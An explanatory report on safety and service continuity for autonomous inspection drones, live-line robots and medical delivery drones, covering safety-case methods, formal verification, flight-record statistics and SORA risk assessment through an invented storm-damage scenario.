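# Safety and continuity of autonomous systems in infrastructure inspection and emergency logistics

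## What these systems do, and what safety and continuity mean

An autonomous system is a machine that makes some decisions without direct human control. In infrastructure inspection and emergency logistics, the machine is usually a drone, a ground robot or an underwater vehicle. The term also covers the software and ground equipment, such as a drone's charging dock and the radio link to the control room. Electricity companies, hospitals and fire services use these systems for work that would otherwise send people up a pylon, close to a live conductor or across town in traffic. A person usually supervises, often from far away and sometimes while watching several machines.

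Much of the recent interest is in drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the pilot cannot see the drone directly. After Hurricane Helene cut off communities in western North Carolina in September 2024, responders used drones to find blocked roads and landslides. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi for the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that US rules held back many of the most useful flights by requiring a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in view. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grants exceptions case by case. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in the first phase of the FAA's BEYOND trial programme flew more than 48,000 BVLOS operations. A general rule was still under government review in early December 2026, days before its legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches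 December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### Inspection, emergency delivery and field service

PSEG's *Using Drones To Help Strengthen Reliability and Safety Across New Jersey* (2026), a company statement of 27 October, describes inspection work at PSE&G, the group's electricity utility. The FAA recently cleared the utility's docked drones for BVLOS flight, with one remote pilot overseeing up to four at a time. PSE&G also used drones after severe thunderstorms in July. In one case, drone pictures of a backyard area that crews could not easily reach allowed the utility to send the right crew and materials. PSEG estimates that customers in that one case got their power back several hours sooner than they might have otherwise. PSEG does not claim that the July flights were autonomous or out of the pilot's sight.

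An operator can have permission to fly before it has a working service. The New York Power Authority, which runs 1,550 miles of transmission line, has received the same permission for one pilot to operate four drones. When the American Public Power Association reported on the permission, the authority was still writing its operating procedures and validating the technology.

Emergency delivery systems have shorter records. The drone company Archer First Response Systems has flown emergency kits in two Florida counties since May 2024. The kits can include a defibrillator, a portable device that reads the heart's rhythm and gives a shock if needed. The company's founder put the total at 15 emergency calls, according to HealthDay's *Drones Could Soon Fly Blood, Defibrillators And Medicine To Patients* (2026), published on 24 November. Local officials in western Sweden say defibrillator drones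 cover about 15% of the region's population. Archer's next project, whole blood for badly bleeding patients in Hillsborough County, Florida, was weeks from launch when HealthDay wrote.

Routine medical transport has advanced further. Apian, which runs a drone network for London hospitals, has carried more than 13,000 clinical items since October 2024 by its own count, according to DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026). The original route links two hospitals 1.3 miles apart and takes about four minutes by drone, compared with more than half an hour by road. But the drones on that route carry urgent laboratory samples and fly only on weekdays from nine to four.

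Field service means that the robot operates or repairs the equipment itself. *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026), a 6 May release from the Chinese utility State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company, describes one such job. Staff checked the robot, its tools and its insulation. A truck with an insulated bucket then lifted the robot to the top of the pole, and operators controlled the process from a terminal on the ground. The robot's vision system located the mounting point on the cross-arm, and its mechanical arms gripped, positioned and fitted a bird repellent while the line stayed live. The company claims that the method completely eliminates the danger of falls and electric shocks, but its first job of this kind, on two poles, is little evidence for so strong a claim.

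Nine power units in China's Heilongjiang province already use two-armed robots that work on live power lines, according to a Russian-language report, *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026). Electricians steer the robots from the ground with a tablet to connect new lines, trim branches and replace surge arresters. Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) describes another robot working on a live 10 kV line in November.

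### Who answers for what

These deployments typically involve five parties. The developer designs and builds the system. The operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for its use. The asset owner owns the line, bridge or plant and acts on inspection findings. A remote supervisor monitors one or more machines and can intervene, and a regulator sets the conditions under which the work may go ahead.

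At PSE&G, the operator and the asset owner are the same company, and the remote pilot is the supervisor. Medical delivery has no asset owner in this sense. The hospital or paramedic depends on the service, and the other duties can be split among several firms. In London, Apian runs the network, and the drone companies Wing and Matternet have supplied the aircraft. The pathology company Synnovis receives the samples, and the Civil Aviation Authority has approved one route until February 2027.

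In the Florida blood programme, a supplier does much of the work, but the county fire service is responsible for the flights. ArcherFRS (2026) installs and maintains the ground stations, monitors the system around the clock, supports the piloting and helps to check the weather. The fire service keeps operational control and holds the FAA waiver. This division is clear on paper, but the fire service would struggle to continue the flights if ArcherFRS withdrew, and its chief depends on the supplier's health checks to know whether a drone is fit to fly.

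According to FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, the proposed US rule would require certified operators to have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Pearl and Badgi read this as a shift of responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, which would also take charge of training. They add that routine BVLOS flight would depend on outside data services and networks as much as on the aircraft. The suppliers of those services can therefore stop drone operations even when the aircraft are working.

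### What the machine decides

These systems can decide how to move, what the sensor data show, and what somebody should do in response, but few make all three kinds of decision.

Autonomy has gone furthest in movement. In the Ningdong job, people chose the pole and the task, and the robot worked out how to move its arms. A drone for underground mines needs more autonomy. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on such a drone. It has no satellite positioning, and if it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land without help.

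Interpretation is a separate task, and software often does it after the flight. ComEd, the Chicago electricity utility, is piloting the use of drones and AI to search for damaged poles (CBS News, *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles*, 2026). Interpreting an image may show that an insulator has cracked, but recommending that a crew go to that pole before the others also requires judging urgency, access and available staff. In PSEG's account of the July storms, people made that judgement themselves after looking at the pictures.

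An error has different effects in each group. A misread photograph does no harm until somebody acts on it, and a second look may catch the mistake, but a wrong movement next to a live conductor does damage at once. *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*, a Chinese business report (林, 2026), gives this as a reason why live work, complex repairs and sudden faults remain hard for robots while routine inspection spreads. The 2026 purchasing plan of State Grid, China's largest grid company, is consistent with this. Of the 8,500 machines in the plan, 5,000 are four-legged robots, 3,000 are two-armed inspection robots, and only 500 are humanoids for live-line work.

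### When stopping safely ends the service

Safety means keeping the risk of harm to people, property and the environment acceptably low. Continuity is the ability to keep delivering a service at an agreed minimum level during a disruption, and to restore it afterwards. Regulators largely decide how much risk is acceptable, while the operator and those who depend on the service decide the minimum level. A system can be safe without providing continuity. For example, a drone that never leaves its dock harms nobody below but provides no service.

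To deal with doubt, designers give the system a minimum risk condition, a state it moves to when it cannot safely continue, such as landing, stopping or returning to base. Safety and continuity conflict when designers decide how much doubt should trigger this move. A drone that lands at the first doubt protects bystanders but leaves the line uninspected or the hospital without blood. If designers let it continue through more doubt, more missions will finish, but some flights will continue when they should have stopped.

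The harm from an interrupted flight depends on what the drone is doing. An operator can usually repeat a routine survey the next day. In cardiac arrest, however, the odds of survival fall by 7% to 10% with each minute without a shock, according to an American Heart Association estimate that HealthDay cites. ArcherFRS lists both strict weather and airspace limits and round-the-clock readiness among the demands of its blood service. In bad weather, the drone alone cannot meet both demands. An ambulance or a courier has to cover the gap, so the continuity of the service depends partly on that backup.

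Grounding a drone can also do harm by moving risk onto other people. PSEG uses drones partly to keep employees away from heights and damaged equipment, so on a day when the drones stay in their docks, somebody may have to climb. An operator that considers only the harm a drone could do in the air will ground it too readily.

Stopping is not always the safest thing a machine can do, either. The project on mine drones treated collision with the mine's structures as a hazard that could, at worst, cause a fire or explosion, so the choice of route and landing place matters as much as the decision to turn back. Farrell and colleagues also describe an underwater vehicle that follows cables or pipes through ocean currents. If it cut its motors, it could drift. A live-line robot that stops while holding a half-fitted part has arguably left the line in a worse state than before it started.

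Better equipment eases the conflict between safety and continuity. With a second radio link, for example, a drone faces fewer situations where it is unclear whether to continue, so it crashes less often and completes more missions. But operators must set the limit for the machines they currently have.

### A damaged line after a storm

In this invented case, a storm crosses a rural district overnight and a power line fails. The line runs through farmland and then a village, where it passes close to houses. The electricity company owns the line and also flies the drones that inspect it, so it is both asset owner and operator. It has five drones, all of one model, and one remote supervisor in a control room. The drones receive commands and send pictures over the public mobile network, which has patchy coverage along the route. Software marks suspected damage in the pictures and proposes where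 the repair crew, which is waiting at the depot, should go first.

Professional Security reports that British Transport Police already fly drones from seven docking sites, controlled from one centre in London over a public mobile network. It is less clear how far mobile networks can support aviation safety. Mondaq's *From Bars To Blue Sky* describes a US government programme that is testing whether these networks can carry control links and collision-avoidance data, with modules on up to 200 drones at a time. Storms add to the difficulty because they can damage the network as well as the power line.

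Suppose one of the drones loses its connection over the last field before the village. Landing there is probably harmless, but it leaves the village end of the line uninspected. The drone might find the fault if it keeps flying, but it would pass over people who have come out to look at the damage, and its supervisor could no longer intervene. The company has to choose the drone's response before take-off, and to choose well it must answer three separate questions.

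Whether a drone is safe to run depends on the place and the task as well as the machine, since a fall that would be harmless in a field could injure someone in a village. Companies present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and regulators have their own approval rules. The 48,000 BVLOS operations in the BEYOND programme show that such flights are feasible on a large scale, but without a record of what went wrong, the total is little help in judging the risk over a particular village.

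Continuity means that the service is available when the company needs it. A safe drone may still be unable to fly in the wind that follows a storm, and if a company has five drones of the same model, a problem that grounds one will probably ground all five. Demonstrations can be misleading about availability. POWER's *77 Miles, One Drone* reports that in February 2026 the drone maker Censys inspected 77.7 miles of Florida transmission corridor in a single operation and had an analysis of the vegetation near the line in under five hours. The range and speed are impressive, but the crew had spent 21 hours planning the flight, which is too long when a village is without power.

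A drone can fly safely, arrive on time and still make a wrong recommendation, such as sending the crew to the wrong pole. The usual evidence that recommendations are right is an accuracy figure from the developer. Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines* reports recognition accuracy above 95% for a robot that checks a string of 35 insulators in six minutes. A single accuracy figure does not separate missed defects from false calls, in which the robot reports a defect that is not there. A false call sends the crew on a wasted drive, while a missed defect may lead the company to switch the line back on with a broken insulator above somebody's house.

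## The safety case and how much testing can support it

Before the electricity company lets a drone keep flying over the village without a link, it needs reasons that its own engineers, a regulator and perhaps a court could check. It sets these out in the safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of York method for building a safety case in eight stages, each of which ends with a part of the written argument. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage, and most of the rest dates from 2022. The method covers the problems that autonomy adds and relies on the developer already doing ordinary safety engineering.

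The argument has two branches. The first is that the machine is sufficiently safe inside its operating context, meaning the conditions for which somebody has shown it to be safe. The second is that it stays sufficiently safe if it ends up outside those conditions.

### Setting the limits of the claim

The developer first describes the operating context, which includes what the machine will do by itself, its surroundings, and the scenarios it may meet there. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. A model of an office that lists only "walls" does not distinguish the translucent ones, which a laser scanner may fail to detect, and a model of a pedestrian area that lists only "people" does not distinguish children from adults. But too much detail creates too many combinations to analyse.

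For the storm drones, the model must include the wind limit, the mobile coverage along the route, the houses, and the people who come out to look at the damage. It must also include the damaged line, since a conductor that has come off its insulator no longer hangs where the map shows it. Nobody can list every scenario on an open site, and a scenario missing from the list gets no analysis or safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the list with records from machines already in the field.

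In Stage 2, the developer searches for hazardous scenarios. The developer breaks each scenario into steps, marks the points where the machine has to decide, and compares the real situation with the machine's model of it for every available option. For example, if the drone that has lost its link over the last field lands there, it may injure someone it has not detected. If it falsely detects a person in an empty field, it hovers and drains its battery, and it may later come down somewhere worse. A test that counted only missed people would overlook that danger. The drone can also choose badly when its model is correct, so the analysis has to cover decisions as well as detection.

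In stage 3, the developer writes a safe operating concept, which sets requirements for behaviour observable from outside the machine, such as "If the control link fails, the drone shall not enter the airspace above the village." Rules about the radio's software belong to a later stage of design. The concept can also define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies after a failure. When the signal is weak, for example, the company could keep its drones over farmland, or let them fly as far as before but not leave their planned route for a closer look at damage. In either case, the company would lose some of the inspection it wanted.

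### From requirements to tests

The developer next passes each requirement down through the design (stage 4), from the whole drone to its subsystems to single components. A requirement's original meaning can be lost in this process. The village rule, for example, becomes one limit on how long the drone may take to detect a lost link and another on how far off its position estimate may be. Somebody then has to explain why a drone that keeps to both limits will stay out of the village. If a purchased radio cannot meet its limit, the developer changes the design and works through the requirements again.

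In the design (stage 5), Hawkins and colleagues look for robustness against surprises, tolerance of known faults, and a runtime monitor, which is a simpler component that watches the machine and can trigger a fallback. Duplicating a part helps only if the copies differ, because two identical position receivers, for example, will probably fail together when interference reaches both. Someone independent of the designers reviews the design, and for a high-risk system that person may have to come from another organisation.

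A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions. In stage 6 a team looks for such failures by going through each part of the design with a list of prompts, such as "more", "less" and "other than". Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. A plausible-looking position that is 80 metres out would be erroneous but credible. Near a village it could be worse than no position at all, because nothing would trigger the drone to stop. Every fix changes the design, so the team has to search again.

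Stage 7 deals with operation outside the operating context. The machine has to recognise the boundary with imperfect sensors, so it needs a margin. In one example from the guidance, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. The developer also examines how control passes to a person at the boundary, and plans what the machine will do if it cannot get back inside. Handover can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over an automated car. In the storm case, the most important failure is loss of the link, and a remote supervisor cannot take over without it.

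The last stage, verification, produces evidence that the machine meets its requirements. Tests of the real machine are the most direct evidence, but they cover few of the possible situations. Simulation covers many more, including dangerous ones, provided the simulated site resembles the real one. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of the system always has a stated property. The proof covers every case in the model, but every model leaves things out. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to combine proofs with tests. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation until work with physical hardware exposed its limits.

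### Part of the argument for the storm flight

For the drone near the village, the top claim might be "The drone remains sufficiently safe for people on the ground after it loses its control link on this route." The table lists sub-claims that could support this claim. Its figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence the company could offer | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating context matches this route after a storm | Site survey, coverage measurements after earlier storms, review by line crews | A mast fails and coverage differs from every earlier measurement |
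| The drone notices a lost link within two seconds | Bench tests and flights in which engineers cut the link | The link slows down without failing completely |
| Without a link, the drone does not cross the village boundary | Proof about the decision logic, simulation, flights towards a mock boundary in open country | The position is wrong but credible |
| The drone can land in the field without hitting anybody | Detection trials with adults and children, in rain and poor light | Somebody runs towards the drone as it descends |
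| If wind pushes the drone over the boundary, it takes the least risky way out | Analysis of conditions outside the context, simulation with strong gusts | The battery is too low for the planned response |

The rows depend on one another. Even a flawless proof in the third row assumes that the drone's position estimate is accurate, so a position error could undermine the claims in both that row and the last one. The company also has to argue that its test conditions resemble the field after a storm, because a detection trial proves little if the volunteers stood still in bright jackets.

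### What SACE leaves to other methods

The software that detects people in the field learned from example pictures, so a reviewer cannot check it line by line like ordinary code. For such components, Hawkins and colleagues refer developers to York's companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The developer translates a safety requirement into measurable performance, such as the share of people the detector must find from a given height and how far that share may fall in poor light. The developer must also justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then test the trained model on data not used in training. Finally, the developer checks the component inside the whole system. For the storm drones, the data may be the hardest part to justify,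 because pictures of volunteers on a sunny airfield are weak evidence that the software will detect people in dark raincoats beside a fallen line.

SACE covers work before deployment. Its users have to consider later operation and maintenance, but the guidance does not describe how to manage safety once the machine is in service. It also covers only one autonomous system at a time, treating other machines as part of the surroundings and excluding the additional risks of machines that work together. An operator could therefore have a sound safety argument for each of five drones without having considered what happens if all five lose the network and head for the same landing place.

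The method also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, although the argument depends on it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars that offered the public three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something better than the average driver. None attracted a majority. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (2022), one of the documents the York authors recommend alongside SACE, comes from SASWG, a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. It sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which its users must interpret and justify for themselves.

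The people who bear a risk are often not the ones who decide whether it is acceptable. In the storm case, the villagers bear most of the risk from a falling drone, but the company and the regulator make that decision. Aviation authorities provide part of the missing standard for acceptable risk through SORA, their method for setting requirements based on the risk of a drone operation.

### A mine drone and a nuclear robot

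Two research projects show what evidence for such arguments looks like. In the mine-drone project, ASUMI (Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection), the team concentrated on the drone's automatic return after a failure, according to Farrell and colleagues. It assessed hazards and risks, derived safety requirements, and analysed dependent failures, in which one fault causes others or several share a cause. It then carried out verification and confirmed the safety measures. The team used a PX4 Vision Kit, a small development drone, in the laboratory, along with Aloft, a simulator that models mines and obstacles such as people.

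Farrell and colleagues present ASUMI as an example of how to combine a realistic test setting with an explicit safety case. ASUMI shows how a team can trace a protective function from hazard to test. Their summary gives no failure rate or number of trials, so a mine operator could not use it to estimate how often the drone returns home.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A separate controller, the safety wrapper, sits between the navigation software and the motors. If radiation passes one threshold, the wrapper slows the robot. If it passes a higher threshold, the wrapper stops the robot until somebody retrieves it. Once radiation has triggered either response, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator and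 the navigation software.

The researchers modelled the wrapper and checked it with FDR4, a program that examines every state a model can reach. FDR4 found 209 states and confirmed that the wrapper never gets stuck and behaves predictably, with no arbitrary choice between responses. These results are useful, but they cover only the wrapper's logic. They don't show whether the radiation sensor works, or whether stopping is wise when the robot has just measured critical radiation at that spot and a person may have to go in and fetch it.

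The researchers used another program, PRISM, to calculate probabilities. Their model assumes a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so the total chance over four moves cannot exceed about 4%. That limit is only as accurate as the assumed 1%.

The same model also shows that a formal property can differ from the requirement it is meant to express. The researchers describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, but their printed formula requires every mission to meet warning-level radiation at some point and to be in the slower mode when it does. With the model's own numbers, about 63% of missions would finish without meeting any raised radiation, so the formula would be false even for a perfect wrapper. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to justify that each formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement. This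 example shows that without such a justification, a passed or failed check can be misread.

### What a clean flight record can prove

Operators often rely on experience instead of proofs, reasoning that the drone has flown thousands of times without incident. They can use such a record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If every flight has the same probability p of a given event, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is very close to 3/n. After 300 flights without the event, an operator could rule out rates above about 1% at this confidence level. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such flights.

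The 48,000 BVLOS flights in the FAA's BEYOND programme are one of the larger public totals. If an event never occurred in those flights, the bound on its rate is 3/48,000, or about 6 in 100,000 per flight. A fleet making fifteen flights a day could have such an event about once every three years without contradicting the record. That rate might be tolerable for a forced landing in a field, but hardly for a serious injury.

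The bound applies only to a type of event that never occurred. If the event happened once, the upper limit rises to about 10 in 100,000, and if it happened three times, to about 16 in 100,000. A claim of "no failures" has to be checked separately for each type of event, because a fleet with no injuries could still have lost communication often. FAA's *UAS Monthly Flight Reports User Guide*, for example, covers immediate landings, close encounters with crewed aircraft and, for operators flying under an exemption, each loss of communication longer than six seconds.

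BEYOND's reporting makes this check harder. Under FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports*, operators file a report only for flights that had a minor unexpected event, so a missing report can mean that the flight was uneventful or that the operator did not file. DroneLife reports that a government audit of the programme found manual data entry that could introduce errors. The auditors recommended putting all BVLOS flight data into one searchable collection, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

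The flights also probably don't resemble the one over the village. According to the trade article *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that only a "small percentage" of the BVLOS flights took place without human observers. An observer who warns the pilot about a helicopter prevents the event that the storm company wants to count. If 5% of the flights had no observers (an invented figure), the relevant record would shrink to 2,400 flights and the bound would rise to 1 in 800. The Inspector General also criticised the lack of variety among participants and missions, and thousands of similar flights in similar weather are poor evidence about the safety of flying beside a broken line on a gusty morning.

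The US Department of Transportation maintains that BEYOND produced critical safety data for the coming BVLOS rule, but its Inspector General judged the data of limited use for rulemaking. The figures above favour the Inspector General's view, at least for estimating a failure rate. The programme may still have taught the FAA a good deal about procedures and equipment.

### After an update or a move to a new site

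In strict statistical terms, a software update resets the count of incident-free flights to zero, because those flights tested the old version. An update that sharpens the drone's pictures, for example, might slow the computer that monitors the control link, and the old flight record would not reveal this. Moving to a new site changes the conditions even though the software stays the same. Ten thousand flights over farmland include few encounters with cranes or crowds.

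The company therefore needs to control changes. It can refuse automatic updates, record the software version with every flight, and require the maker to explain what has changed. Its engineers can then mark each safety-case claim that relies on the changed part and decide which evidence to renew. Updating one drone first would limit the damage from a bad release, although the company would have to support two versions for a while.

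Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking each claim in the safety case to the model or result that supports it, and estimating the effort needed to renew that evidence. After a change, analysts would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then prioritize them by effort and danger. The researchers' software already reruns PRISM and rewrites the matching part of the argument whenever an engineer saves a changed property file. Engineers still link the FDR4 results by hand, and the monitors that would reopen a claim during operation have only been planned.

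Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate more of the steps from written requirements to proof. Engineers write requirements in restricted English, templates convert them into formal statements, and several proof tools check the statements. Yan and colleagues tried the approach on cases that included a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. They write that if the software changes but the requirements do not, the safety argument can update without human help. This is valuable for proofs about models, but a computer cannot regenerate evidence that comes from flight experience.

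Discarding all the old flights after a small update seems wasteful, and conservative Bayesian inference can preserve some of their value. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives how likely each possible failure rate is before the new evidence. Few engineers could defend a full prior, so the conservative version requires only a statement they can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

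Let θ be the engineers' initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and let b be the larger rate that they need to rule out. After n clean flights, the worst-case odds that the true rate is no higher than b are:

θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − b))ⁿ

If b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean flights to reach 95% confidence from flights alone. That would take five and a half years at fifteen flights a day. If its engineers start with 90% confidence in the lower rate, ε, they need about 8,300 flights, which takes a year and a half. If they start with 50% confidence, they need about 32,700, more than the 30,000 needed from flights alone. Design reviews, proofs and component tests therefore reduce the flying needed only if they justify strong confidence in the lower rate.

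After an update, the engineers also have to judge whether the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Suppose they were 95% confident that the old version met its limit, and they are 90% confident that the update made nothing worse. They can then be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the limit, whether or not the two judgements are independent. Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new software, can help justify the 90%. The same reasoning works for a new site only if the engineers can defend the claim that conditions there are no harder.

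Using the old version's probability distribution as a starting point for the new one and continuing to count can give a result that is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new software is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues show this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020).

### The dispute over safety cases

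In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people writing a safety case will look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence against it, because their task is to show that it is safe. She wanted engineers to search instead for ways the system could cause harm. She also complained that the literature on safety cases consisted largely of opinions and instructions, with little careful comparison between safety cases and other approaches.

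Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. The work became a paper exercise, and they missed dangers that a careful analysis should have caught.

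The Nimrod's long record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because engineers had changed the aircraft over the years. The review traced the fire to a combination of fuel and hot air ducts that included later additions. Decades of flying could not show that each new combination was safe, just as a drone's flights before an update are weaker evidence of its safety afterward.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep the practice and improve it. He proposed the name "risk case" and called for short, accessible documents, proportionate to the danger and written by people who know the system. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) offered a more technical reply. It asks writers to look actively for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. A defeater for the storm case might be that a monitor built to detect a dead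 link misses a slow one.

SACE has some protection against confirmation bias too. Its users search for hazardous scenarios before they write requirements, look for new failures after each design change, and have other people review the work. But its templates still begin with claims of success, such as that the developer has identified all hazardous scenarios. A team in a hurry could fill them in with much the same attitude Haddon-Cave found.

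Leveson is right about the incentive, and the replies work only if somebody has the time and authority to disagree. The electricity company could pay an outside team to argue that its drone will injure someone in the village, and refuse to fly until its own engineers have answered that argument. Her complaint about missing comparisons is harder to answer. Serious accidents are rare, and organisations that write careful safety cases are probably careful in other ways, so it would be hard to isolate the document's own effect even in a large study.

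## How drone flights are approved

Many aviation authorities take their standard of acceptable risk for drones from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step process. SORA was developed by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of regulators whose guidelines have no legal force until an authority adopts them. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5. SORA covers drones that fall between small ones flown under simple general rules and aircraft that need full certification.

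JARUS aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who aren't involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in airspace where pilots are mostly responsible for avoiding each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures to match crewed aviation because it believes society already accepts that level of risk. If the storm company's five drones make a total of fifteen half-hour flights a day, the ground target means fewer than one death in about 365 years.

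Nobody can confirm a rate this low by counting flights. SORA therefore estimates what an out-of-control drone could hit and limits how often control may be lost. When there is more to hit, the limit is stricter and the operator must provide more evidence. The Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) indicates how much evidence is required, on a scale from I to VI.

### Ground risk on the storm route

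In step 1, the company describes the operation, including the drone, the route and what the crew will do if something goes wrong. It also draws three zones on the map. The first is the flight geography, where the drone normally stays. The second is the contingency volume around it, where the drone may stray while the crew or the autopilot brings it back. The outermost zone is the ground risk buffer, where a drone that has gone out of control should come down. A simple starting rule is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so a drone flying at 60 metres needs a buffer about 60 metres wide.

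The company then works out the ground risk class (step 2) from the drone's size, its top speed and the population density beneath the three zones. The most crowded part of the route sets the class. On the farmland flight, the drone must turn back well before the first house, because homes inside the buffer could put the whole flight in the village's class.

Suppose the drone measures 0.9 metres between its outermost blade tips and has a top speed of 23 metres per second. This puts it in the smallest size group, for drones up to 1 metre and 25 metres per second. The farmland has 20 people per square kilometre and gets class 3, while the village has 1,200 and gets class 5. (Both densities are invented.) A two-metre drone would be one class higher in each place.

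The company can lower the class (step 3) by reducing the number of people a falling drone could hit, or the harm it would do. Lowering the class by one point usually requires a tenfold reduction. Sheltering is often the easiest point to claim, since a drone too light to break through a roof threatens only people outdoors. But EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the EU aviation agency's text of SORA, also requires that buildings protect most of the people below. The company can't meet that requirement after a storm if most of the villagers are outside looking at the damage.

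A crew can take off another point if it can spot people on the ground and keep the drone away from them, but a remote supervisor cannot do this without a link. An automatic parachute works without anyone watching, and it can take off one point if test data support it, which brings the village down to class 4. The company must then redraw its buffer, because a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind.

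### Air risk and the overall level

The air risk class (step 4) runs from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d, where they are common. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a briefing based on a draft of version 2.5, puts rural airspace below 150 metres in class b, urban airspace in class c and the surroundings of airports in class d. A village probably counts as urban, because EASA's 2025 text defines rural airspace as lying outside populated areas, which include any part of a settlement with substantial residential use.

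The company can now look up the SAIL for each flight (step 7). The farmland flight, with ground class 3 and air class b, needs SAIL II. The village flight, with ground class 5 and air class c, needs SAIL IV. The air risk alone would require SAIL IV, so even a 250-gram drone, which gets ground class 1 almost anywhere, would need it to fly out of sight over the village.

A parachute alone therefore leaves the village flight at SAIL IV. Cutting the air risk to class b without a parachute also leaves it at SAIL IV, because ground class 5 leads to that level too. The company needs both measures to reach SAIL III.

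To reduce air risk (step 5), the company can fly when traffic is light, ask for the airspace to be closed temporarily, or show that crewed aircraft are rarer than the class assumes. Traffic data from ordinary mornings would not be enough to show this after a storm, which can bring out rescue and survey helicopters. Using an observer may work better. JARUS lowers the air risk by one class if the pilot can see the drone or has an observer standing alongside. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) extends this to observers posted elsewhere, as long as the pilot or an observer always has the drone in view and they can talk in real time. Posting a line worker with a radio in the village as an observer might therefore help the application more than using a better drone.

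Operators can also fly close to the line. In the 2023 briefing's examples, a drone within 15 metres of an obstacle taller than 20 metres is in class a, because crewed aircraft keep clear of obstacles. EU member states do not yet agree on the exact distances.

The company must deal with any remaining collision risk during the flight (step 6). Class a has no requirement, class b has a low one and class c has a medium one. In class b, JARUS expects a low-flying drone to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly.

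| | Farmland | Village | Village with parachute and lower air risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per km² (invented) | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Ground risk class before mitigation | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Final ground risk class | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c | b |
| SAIL | II | IV | III |
| Containment | Low | Low | Low |

### Containment

A drone approved to fly over the farmland could still malfunction and fly into the village, so Step 8 covers the adjacent area, which is the land beyond the buffer that an out-of-control drone could reach. This area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. The storm drone would cover 4.1 kilometres in that time, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies.

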